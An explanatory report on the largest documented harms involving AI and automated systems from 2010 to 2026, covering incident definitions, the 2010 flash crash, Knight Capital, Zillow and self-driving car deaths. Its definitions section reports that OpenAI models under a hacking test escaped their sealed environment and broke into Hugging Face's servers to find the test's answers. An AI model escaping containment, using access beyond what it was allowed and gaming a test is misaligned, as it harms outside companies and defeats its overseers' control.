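# The largest documented harms involving AI systems, 2010 to 2026

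## What counts as a harm involving AI, and how is its size measured?

An AI-involved harm is actual damage to people, property or institutions in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or another automated decision system, was part of the causal chain. Cases since 2010 include market crashes that trading programs contributed to, deaths in collisions with self-driving cars, welfare payments that government software wrongly stopped, and break-ins by AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own). Researchers and governments keep lists of these harms, but the lists disagree, partly about facts and often about definitions. Changing the definition can change which event ranks as the largest.

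### Incidents and hazards

Much of the vocabulary comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. Harm to health includes psychological damage, and harm to property includes financial loss. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, including a near miss.

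The OECD scheme also defines a serious incident, which involves a death or comparably grave damage, and a disaster, which disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. Neither definition includes a numerical threshold, and Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide how severe a harm must be to count as "serious".

In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing its models' hacking ability in a sealed computing environment. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the models escaped and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of the answers to the test. *The Risks*, Globaia's web survey of AI failures, applies the OECD terms and classes the event as an incident because the models compromised real systems. The escape would have been a hazard if engineers had stopped the models at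 the edge of the test environment.

Other lists define an incident differently. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system, according to its editors' guide, as quoted in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). The same near miss can therefore be an incident in that database and a hazard in the OECD's monitor. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) treats the definition as unsettled. Only the narrower definition works for a ranking by size, because a near miss has no deaths or losses to count.

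### Which systems count as AI

Several of the older cases involve programs that followed rules people had written by hand. They belong in the record under the OECD's definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The OECD's *What is AI?*, an explainer on the wording that member countries agreed in 2023, explains that the inference may rest on human-written rules. Its examples include a driving system with a rule to stop at a red light and the chess computer Deep Blue. Engineers gave Deep Blue the rules of the game, and its strength came from searching through possible continuations.

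The explainer acknowledges that there is no sharp boundary between AI and other software. Most people no longer consider optical character recognition, which turns a scanned page into text, to be AI, though they once did and it uses standard AI methods. Even a simple system can be risky. A few lines of code that decide who gets a benefit can hurt a great many people if an agency applies them to everyone in its records.

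Some limit is still necessary, or every computer failure would qualify. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study that pooled records from three public databases, leaves out spyware, ordinary malware and generic IT failures unless AI is part of how they work. That rule excludes a payroll server that crashes because its disk is full, but includes a program that calculates who owes the state money and then sends the demand, since that program fits the OECD definition. Excluding such rule-based programs would make the early 2010s look much safer than they were and the later growth in harms look steeper.

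### Direct action, assistance and disputed involvement

The phrase "directly or indirectly" covers many kinds of involvement. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists six ways an AI system can be linked to an incident, including direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act and human error, and allows several to apply at once. To compare the worst cases, it is enough to sort them by who or what did the damage.

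Direct action means the system's own output or movement did the damage, with no person deciding in between. One example is a self-driving car that misreads a road signal and hits another car. The Hugging Face break-in also counts, because OpenAI had set the models a list of test problems and nobody had told them to attack another company.

Assistance means that a person caused the harm using an AI system, as when a fraudster clones an executive's voice to talk a clerk into a bank transfer. The person need not intend harm. One of the OECD's examples is a physician who accepts a wrong treatment recommendation from a diagnostic tool. This counts as assistance because the physician made the decision.

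Disputed involvement covers cases in which an AI system was in use but its contribution is contested or unknown. For example, an army that owns software for proposing targets bombs a house, and no outsider can establish whether the software proposed that target.

Some cases are hard to classify. The OECD's table lists a fraud filter that misses a theft as a "direct" link, although a thief took the money. Calling this direct action makes sense only where the filter alone decided whether the payment went through.

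Better record-keeping is unlikely to eliminate the disputed group. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 catalogued incidents, concludes that uncertainty about the cause, the extent of the harm or the technical details of the system is unavoidable in incident reporting. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), a proposal for deciding which events deserve an international alert, the first test is whether AI was a causal factor, and events that fail it are excluded. That suits an alert system, which has to act on what is known at the time. In a historical record, the same test would leave out events that may turn out to be among the deadliest, so it is better to list them under a separate label and give the ranking with and without them.

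### Deaths, money and people affected

Perset and colleagues propose a reporting form with a field for quantifying harm. The options are economic losses, deaths, injuries, the number of people or groups affected, and compensation. Comparisons rely mostly on deaths, money and people affected, which do not convert into one another. "People affected" is the least precise of these because someone who lost a home and someone who received one mistaken letter each add one to the count.

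Financial measures of harm look exact but cause the most confusion. A paper loss is a fall in the market value of something the owner still holds. If a share drops from $40 to $30 and recovers within the hour, someone who kept it has lost nothing, but someone who sold at $30 has a realised loss of $10. Headlines about market crashes usually give the paper figure, which can be hundreds of times the realised one. Even a realised trading loss may be a transfer to another trader, since whoever bought at $30 is $10 better off.

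Loss figures for thefts need to account for recovered money. The gross loss is the amount stolen, and the net loss is what remains after police, banks or the victims recover some of it. If thieves take $100 million and investigators recover $60 million within a year, the gross loss is $100 million and the net loss is $40 million. Compensation is a separate measure, because the amount a company agrees to pay in a court settlement may be far from what the victims lost.

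### One event or a running total

A faulty benefits program can harm people through a hundred thousand separate letters over several years, and whether that counts as one harm or a hundred thousand is a matter of convention. *Whose Risks Count?* treats one harmful event or one continuous episode as one incident, which includes any later lawsuits, fines and recalls. A language model groups the records and is instructed to keep them separate when unsure, because wrongly merging two incidents erases one of them, which is worse than leaving a duplicate.

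Other schemes more readily count small incidents together. Perset and Aranda chose the phrase "series of events" partly so that many small incidents could add up to a serious one. The alert criteria in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* group small incidents that share a root cause within a set period, an idea borrowed from an EU law on the digital resilience of financial firms.

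Diffuse harm is damage that builds up over many people or decisions, with no single disaster. Tools built around single events tend to miss it. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy* uses a language model to rate each entry in the AI Incident Database on 13 types of harm, but it notes that it does not capture diffuse harms such as the displacement of workers. A fair comparison does not mix single events with totals. For example, the yearly total of deaths in automated car crashes does not show how bad the worst crash was.

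### How large is "large"?

The best-known numerical thresholds for harm in AI legislation are in *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or the equivalent of a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

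A trading program from 2010 could not meet that definition, however much damage it caused. The numbers are still useful as yardsticks, but they don't mark a natural boundary. An earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, and legislators later halved it. A federal draft, the Great American AI Act, uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, ArcaMax reported.

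The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, sets a lower bar. It would require developers of the most expensive AI systems to report certain incidents within 15 days and to be able to shut the systems down. One such incident is conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or at least $100 million in economic damages. Other incidents, such as sabotage of a shutdown instruction, have no minimum size. The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it is unclear whether the Hugging Face case would count. OpenAI's models were under test when they broke in, but the bill describes red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the models had left theirs.

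Researchers sometimes use "catastrophic" for much larger harms than legislation does. On the severity scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the category starts above one million deaths or at $100 billion in financial loss. Dividing each financial threshold by the corresponding human one gives $20 million per person killed or seriously injured under SB 53, $10 million per death in the Kill Switch Act and $100,000 per death on the experts' scale. These figures aren't meant as the price of a life, but they give a rough idea of how arbitrary the pairings are, which is a good reason to keep deaths and dollars in separate columns.

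### What would have happened anyway

SB 53 also has exclusions. A risk does not count if it comes from information that was already publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). Nor does harm count if the model acted together with other software and did not materially contribute. Behind both lies the idea of counterfactual harm, the part of the damage that would not have happened without the AI system:

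counterfactual harm = harm with the AI system − harm without it

In law, a model either contributed materially to the damage or it didn't, and if it did, all the damage counts. Counterfactual harm is the total harm minus the harm that would have happened without the AI. If a gang steals $50 million with the help of a language model and would have stolen $45 million without it, the total harm is $50 million and the counterfactual harm is $5 million. Counterfactual harm can also be negative. If automated cars kill four people on roads where human drivers would have killed ten, the total harm is four deaths and the counterfactual harm is minus six.

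The harm that would have happened without the AI system is never observed, so someone has to estimate it from comparable drivers, earlier thefts or the gang's own record. The estimate depends on whether the alternative was no automation at all or a competitor's slightly worse program. Most sources therefore give total harm, which is an upper limit on the counterfactual harm.

The number of harms also depends on exposure, the amount a system is used, which may be measured in miles driven, users or transactions. Suppose automated cars kill two people in 100 million miles one year and six in 600 million miles the next. Deaths have tripled, but the rate per mile has halved. Exposure also affects how bad the single worst event is likely to be, because more miles give more chances for a freak accident even if the cars have not changed.

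### An invented year

Suppose four things happen in one country within a year. A trading firm's rule-based program floods the stock market with wrong orders. Shares lose $20 billion and regain it within the hour, the exchange cancels other investors' trades, and the firm has a realised loss of $300 million. Thieves who used a language model to write their attack code steal $900 million from a cryptocurrency exchange, and police recover $700 million of it. A welfare agency's rule-based program wrongly withholds an average of $1,000 each from 400,000 people, and the agency repays nothing. An air strike on a building kills 60 people, and the army will not disclose whether its targeting software chose the target.

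| Event | Involvement | Deaths | Gross realised loss | Loss after recovery | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading fault | Direct action | 0 | $300 million | $300 million | 1 firm |
| Theft | Assistance | 0 | $900 million | $200 million | 30,000 customers |
| Withheld benefits | Direct action | 0 | $400 million | $400 million | 400,000 |
| Air strike | Disputed | 60 | unknown | unknown | 60 killed |

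The trading fault is the year's largest event by paper loss, and the theft is the largest by gross realised loss. Once recovered money is subtracted, the withheld benefits are the largest loss at $400 million, but if only single events count, the trading fault is the largest. The benefits program affected the most people. The only deaths were in the air strike, which is a disputed case, so excluding disputed cases brings the year's death toll to zero. If rule-based programs don't count as AI, the trading fault and the benefits program are both excluded, and the theft is the largest by every measure of money.

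Suppose that the thieves would have taken $800 million without the language model, and that human clerks would have wrongly withheld $150 million in benefits. The counterfactual gross losses are $100 million for the theft and $250 million for the benefits. No human trader could have sent the faulty orders fast enough to do the same damage, so the full $300 million counts for the trading fault, which again ranks first.

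Claims about records are ambiguous in the same way. A record event is larger, on a stated measure, than every earlier event in its series. If thieves took $1 billion the following year, the theft would set a record for gross realised loss but fall $19 billion short of the record for paper loss.

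## How much money have automated trading and pricing systems lost?

The best-documented losses from automated trading and pricing are hundreds of millions of dollars each. On August 1, 2012, a faulty program cost the broker Knight Capital more than $460 million. In 2021 the property company Zillow lost about $881 million on a business that bought houses with the help of a pricing model, though people still disagree about how much of that loss came from the model. US share prices collapsed in the flash crash of May 6, 2010, which people often call a trillion-dollar crash, but they largely recovered within half an hour.

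### The flash crash, step by step

The official account is a joint report by the staffs of two US regulators. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's findings at length and adds its own analysis of trading in the E-mini, where the trouble started. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. In May 2010 one contract was worth a little over $50,000.

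At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, on a day when investors were already nervous, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Later accounts identified the company as Waddell & Reed. It used an execution algorithm, a program that breaks a large order into many small ones. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

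Selling under a rule like that can lead to more selling. Suppose 100,000 contracts trade in one minute, so the program sells 9,000 in the next. If short-term traders buy those contracts and quickly resell them to one another, volume might rise to 200,000, and the program would then sell 18,000, even though no long-term investor had bought any. The May 6 sale took about 20 minutes. According to the staff report, the same company had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts of an earlier sale, when it combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account.

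The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. They could hold only a little of what they bought. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined holdings of all the short-term intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. Other firms bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which pushed down share prices too.

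Meanwhile, traders were offering to buy fewer and fewer contracts. According to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC adviser who worked on the investigation, the total across all prices fell from about 100,000 at the start of the day to under 50,000 by mid-afternoon, 15,000 at 2:40 and about 1,000 less than five minutes later. Offers to buy near the current price had stayed stable for most of the day, so a trader who watched only those would have missed the decline.

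At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the E-mini was back at its earlier level by about 2:55.

Many individual shares were still falling. Firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares told Berman's team that they had hit their own risk limits, or had seen prices move so fast that they suspected bad data. Many cut back or stopped trading. With few genuine bids left, some sell orders were filled at stub quotes, which are placeholder bids at absurdly low prices that dealers post without expecting anyone to use them. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50, according to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016), a separate paper with the same main title.

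The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in 324 securities whose prices had moved more than 60 percent from their 2:40 level, according to *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure*, a speech by the SEC's chair at the time (Schapiro, 2010). They did not cancel the trades of investors who had sold at half the earlier price.

### Disagreement about the cause

The staff report attributes the crash to the large sell order in a market already short of buyers. The timing seems to fit this explanation poorly, because the program sold about half of its contracts after 2:45, while the price was recovering. Berman answered that the order caused harm indirectly, by changing how other traders behaved, and that this effect took several minutes to spread.

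High-frequency traders probably did not trigger the crash, but they did little to cushion it, because their programs seem to have kept trading as they normally did. Berman reported that 17 high-frequency firms accounted for 40 to 50 percent of the dollar volume in shares that day, about their usual proportion. They became net sellers as the market fell, and they traded much less after 2:45. In the futures market, Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relation between high-frequency traders' holdings and price changes was the same during the crash as on the three days before. Their study is not fully independent of the official account, since all four authors had worked for the CFTC and the staff report drew on an early version of the paper.

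In 2015 US authorities put forward another cause of the 2010 flash crash. Navinder Sarao, a London trader, had used an automated program for spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, to mislead other traders about supply and demand. He pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and admitted illicit gains of at least $12.8 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. The CFTC sought more than $38 million from him in a separate case, Fortune (2016) reported. He had already spent four months in jail when he was sentenced to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

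The plea doesn't settle whether Sarao caused the crash. The Justice Department's summary of his admissions covers trading from 2009 to 2014 and doesn't specifically mention May 6. Aldrich and colleagues reconstructed the E-mini's order book, the list of waiting buy and sell orders, to the millisecond. They confirmed a heavy build-up of sell orders consistent with Sarao's spoofing, but those orders were far from the current price, and imbalances at that distance had almost no relation to later price movements. They concluded that he was "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash and that the staff's explanation fitted the data.

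They also acknowledged that nobody can rerun the day or inspect the code of the programs that were trading. If some of those programs reacted to orders deep in the book, Sarao could have had an effect that did not show up in the statistics. They also suggested that delays in public price reports may have scared traders off. The recovery began just after the system started to label late reports. Berman's interviews count against this explanation, because most of the firms that withdrew used direct feeds from the exchanges and said the delays had mattered little.

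A fourth explanation is that the links between markets failed. Normally, if the E-mini becomes cheaper than a fund holding the same shares, traders buy the E-mini and sell the fund until the gap closes. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Bart Zhou Yueshen reports from his research with Albert Menkveld that this trade broke down just before the crash, and that the stocks in which it broke down first were the first to fall. The breakdown left a large seller with only the buyers in its own market. Yueshen still considers the true cause unknown.

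The sell order remains the best-supported trigger, and the case that Sarao set off the crash is weak. Under any of these explanations, both automated programs and people contributed. Someone at the fund company decided to sell and chose the program, which then controlled the pace of selling. The earlier five-hour sale is the closest comparison, and it suggests that a different program might have done far less damage, but the market was also under unusual stress on May 6.

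### Why the trillion dollars was not a loss

The crash "temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value", according to a UC Santa Cruz news item (2016). Market value is the latest share price multiplied by the number of shares in existence, most of which nobody is trading at that moment. If an investor in a company with 600 million shares sells 100 of them for a cent each instead of $40, the company's market value drops by about $24 billion, while the investor loses about $4,000.

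Nearly all of the trillion was therefore a paper loss, and two estimates give an idea of how much was realised. Schapiro said that the crash had triggered more than $2 billion of individual investors' stop-loss orders (instructions to sell if a price drops below a set level). As a hypothetical illustration, she said that those investors would have lost over $200 million if each order had sold at 10 percent below the day's closing price. This is much rougher than the estimate by Yueshen and Menkveld, who used the trades of the large seller, a fund company, to calculate that it did between $98.6 million and $229.8 million worse than it should have.

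The two add up to roughly $300 million to $430 million, less than 0.05% of the trillion. Including other sellers would raise the total, but much of the money went to those who bought at the low prices. Schapiro later called it a "very profitable day" for high-frequency traders, according to ICI's *SEC Chairman* (2011).

### Knight Capital

Knight's loss was far smaller than the trillion dollars, but all of it was real, and its cause is much better established. The firm handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order settling the regulator's case, reconstructs the failure in detail. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

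The fault was in a router, a program that took each customer order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had filled the original. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter added up the shares already traded and stopped Power Peg when the order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

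In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program aimed at small investors, due to start on August 1. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which had no working counter and so kept buying and selling after it had filled the customers' orders. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back.

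Knight Capital's staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began running Power Peg as well.

From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no mechanism stopped the router when the account exceeded it. Knight's main risk monitor depended on a person watching the screen and knowing the limits.

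Knight first estimated its loss at $440 million. The SEC later put it at $460 million, or about $10 million for every minute the fault lasted. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so other investors got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have.

The loss brought the firm close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Investors rescued it with $400 million within days, and it merged with a rival, GETCO, in July 2013. This is one of the clearest cases of direct action in the record. People made the mistakes that led to the loss, but no person chose any of the unwanted trades, and almost none of them would have happened without the program.

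### Zillow's house purchases

Zillow's case is harder to classify because people worked alongside the software and could change its prices. The company runs a property website known for the Zestimate, an automatic estimate of a home's value. In 2018 it began buying houses to make light repairs and resell them within a few months, so it needed to forecast their resale prices.

A company that buys houses based on price forecasts can lose money even if the forecasts are right on average. Suppose a model overestimates the value of half of all houses by $20,000 and underestimates the other half by the same amount. Owners usually have information about their house that the model lacks, so they tend to accept offers that are too high and refuse offers that are too low. The company therefore overpays for most of the houses it buys.

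In November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close its house-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It also wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million for the third quarter alone, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. A write-down is a paper loss, realised only if the houses sell for less than they cost. The business lost about $881 million before tax in 2021, but that figure includes staff, renovation and interest, so it overstates the losses from pricing errors. Much of the overpayment went to the people who sold their homes to Zillow.

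Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices, which he said had proved far less predictable than the company expected. Prices had climbed unusually fast in the first half of 2021 and then slowed. Critics pointed to rivals such as Opendoor, which also relied on pricing models and reported no comparable write-down that autumn. Shareholders who sued Zillow alleged that managers had raised offers above the model's prices to buy more houses, which would mean that part of the overpayment was deliberate.

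Opendoor's later results partly support Barton. It lost $928 million in one quarter of 2022, when rising interest rates turned the housing market, so Zillow's model was not the only one to perform badly when the market changed direction. But managers used such forecasts to decide how many houses to buy, and a wrong forecast costs a company far more when it owns thousands of houses than a few hundred. Zillow's loss therefore fits best under assistance, though how much of it the model caused is disputed.

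### Whether the fixes worked

Regulators responded to the flash crash with circuit breakers, which pause trading or limit prices when a market moves too fast. In November 2010, the SEC also adopted the market-access rule, which requires brokers to have controls that block mistaken orders before they reach an exchange.

The first circuit breakers for individual US stocks took effect within weeks of the crash. They stopped trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent in five minutes. By October 2010 they had tripped in about a dozen stocks, Berman reported, and Schapiro noted that a single freak trade could set one off. The SEC later replaced them with "limit up/limit down", which blocks trades outside a moving price band and pauses the stock only if the price stays at the edge of the band. That system would have blocked a trade in Accenture at one cent. A separate market-wide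 breaker had not tripped on May 6 because it required a 10 percent fall in the Dow Jones index. Regulators lowered its first threshold to a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500.

The market-access rule's main requirements already applied to Knight in August 2012, but they did not prevent the loss. Knight's compliance department had judged the firm's controls adequate without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 after leaving test data in a live system, but it fixed only that particular problem. According to the SEC, having a second person check the installation could have prevented the August loss.

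The price bands were severely tested on August 24, 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after a fall in China. SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 stocks and funds. Some funds still traded far below the value of the shares they held, partly because dealers couldn't price a fund while trading in those shares was paused. Berman had described a similar problem in 2010, when each firm had its own rules for pausing. He compared the market to a stadium where everyone can see if the whole crowd sits or stands, but not if half sit and half stand.

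The market-wide circuit breaker tripped four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread, and stopped trading for 15 minutes each time. On March 16 the S&P 500 still closed about 12 percent down. Investors had good reason to sell, and a pause can only give them time to think, so the fall is weak evidence against the breaker. But the halts also didn't test whether the breaker would stop a crash that has no outside cause.

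Markets with no common way to pause trading remained exposed to sudden crashes. On October 7, 2016, the pound fell by about 9 percent against the dollar within minutes in early Asian trading, then recovered most of the loss. Currencies trade through many separate dealers and platforms, so no single exchange could halt all trading.

In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but accidentally created an order for $444 billion. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the order but let the remaining $189 billion through to an execution algorithm. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, and the sales briefly pushed down prices across Europe.

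## How many people have self-driving cars and other automated vehicles killed?

Public records link at least 54 deaths, and perhaps more than 100, to Tesla's driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human driver is supposed to watch the road. Far fewer people have died in crashes with cars built to drive themselves. The best documented case is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people, more than all these car crashes combined, but it is doubtful whether the software responsible counts as AI.

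Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it at all times. At Level 4 the car does all the driving within set limits, such as one city or certain weather, and needs no human driver.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

Uber's car was a Volvo SUV with an experimental driving system and an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. On the evening of March 18, 2018, it was travelling at about 44 mph when Herzberg, 49, pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs what the software did.

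| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between not moving and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
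| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors worked, and the system tracked Herzberg until the impact. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. The design did not account for jaywalkers, according to the report, as quoted in KPBS (2019).

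The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to react in the meantime, but the car gave her no warning when the delay began. When it ended, the software could no longer avoid the collision, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

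Uber limited how hard and how suddenly the software could brake. Under those limits, a full stop from 44 mph takes about 41 metres, a distance the car covers in just over two seconds at that speed. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, so the car could have stopped in time if the software had correctly identified her.

The operator had been looking down at her phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the impact. Police concluded that she had been watching a television show. The NTSB named her distraction the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly, supervising its operators weakly and failing to guard against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had switched off Volvo's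 own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. Its cars had already been in 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode over 18 months, most of them minor, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. The death still fits under direct action because the software was driving and nobody decided to hit Herzberg; the operator failed to intervene.

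### Deaths with Tesla's driver assistance

Tesla sells two Level 2 systems. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead, mainly on highways, and Full Self-Driving (FSD) also handles turns and junctions. Most data on their crashes comes from the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a 2021 rule of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The rule requires manufacturers to report certain crashes of cars with automated driving or Level 2 systems. For Level 2, it covers crashes in which the system was on within 30 seconds of the impact.

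By August 2025, Tesla accounted for 40 of the 43 fatal crashes reported under the order, according to The Verge. These counts exclude crashes before 2021 or outside the United States. According to public testimony to the Oregon Legislature, Autopilot had been involved in 65 deaths by October 2025, and NHTSA investigations or expert testimony had verified 54 of them. The volunteer tracker Tesla Deaths also listed 65, including two involving FSD, so the two counts are probably not independent. A similarly named tracker, Tesla Death, listed 104 Autopilot deaths and 6 FSD deaths by late October 2026. The extra year is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The second tracker relies largely on news reports, so 54 is the safer minimum.

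These totals probably include some deaths that the software did not cause, since a system can be on during a crash that no driver could have avoided. They also miss some deaths. According to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 crash reports, about 85 percent of the industry's total, and blacks out the crash description in almost all of them. Electrek matched the remaining details, such as the town and the time, to local reports, and by mid-October 2026 it had identified nine fatal crashes that police or newspapers had described without mentioning driver assistance. In two of them, in Florida and Arizona, a Tesla had stopped in a live highway lane and another vehicle hit it from behind. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further cases from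 the same kind of filing.

Other manufacturers' systems have also been involved in fatal crashes. In March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a barrier on a Chinese expressway seconds after its driver took over from the driver-assistance system, and three students died.

### The dispute over driver fault

Tesla says the driver is responsible, as the Level 2 label implies. NHTSA partly disagreed in April 2024, after a long investigation of Autopilot. The Verge article *Tesla’s Autopilot and Full Self-Driving linked to hundreds of crashes* reported NHTSA's finding that the system did too little to keep drivers engaged. In 211 of the crashes NHTSA reviewed, a Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard, and 14 people died in those crashes. Tesla can cite the same finding in its defence, since those drivers were not paying attention. NHTSA's answer was that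 a system that makes it easy for drivers to stop watching the road should be designed with inattentive drivers in mind.

In April 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove through a T-junction in Key Largo and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend. The driver was reaching for a phone he had dropped and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. In August 2025, a Florida jury found him 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal.

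The accelerator was also at issue in a crash in Katy, Texas, on June 19, 2026. A Tesla Model 3 left the road and drove into a brick house at high speed, killing Martha Avila, who was inside. The driver told police that driver assistance was on, according to *Tesla Driver Who Plowed Into Texas Home Was Allegedly Using 'Autopilot' Feature* (Gil, 2026). Electrek reported Tesla's reply that he had overridden it. NHTSA opened a special investigation, one of nearly 50 into Tesla crashes since 2016, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). If Tesla is right, the death may have little to do with the software. Crashes like this belong under "disputed involvement" until someone outside the company has examined the car's data. "Direct action" is the better label when the system was clearly steering and nobody overrode it.

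Nobody outside Tesla can calculate whether its systems make driving more or less deadly, because the federal order does not require companies to report how many miles their cars drive. Tesla publishes favourable comparisons, but a letter from two senators lists several problems with them (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Tesla counts its own crashes only if an airbag inflated, but compares them with national figures for crashes after which a vehicle needed towing, a broader and often milder category. It also compares its fairly new cars with an older national fleet. And it attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact. If a driver grabs the wheel six seconds before a crash to correct the software's mistake, Tesla's figures exclude the crash, but the federal ones include it.

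### Cruise and Waymo

The Level 4 program at Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, collapsed after a crash in which nobody died. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but still hit her. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact and made its standard response, pulling over, which dragged her about 20 feet under the car. She survived with serious injuries.

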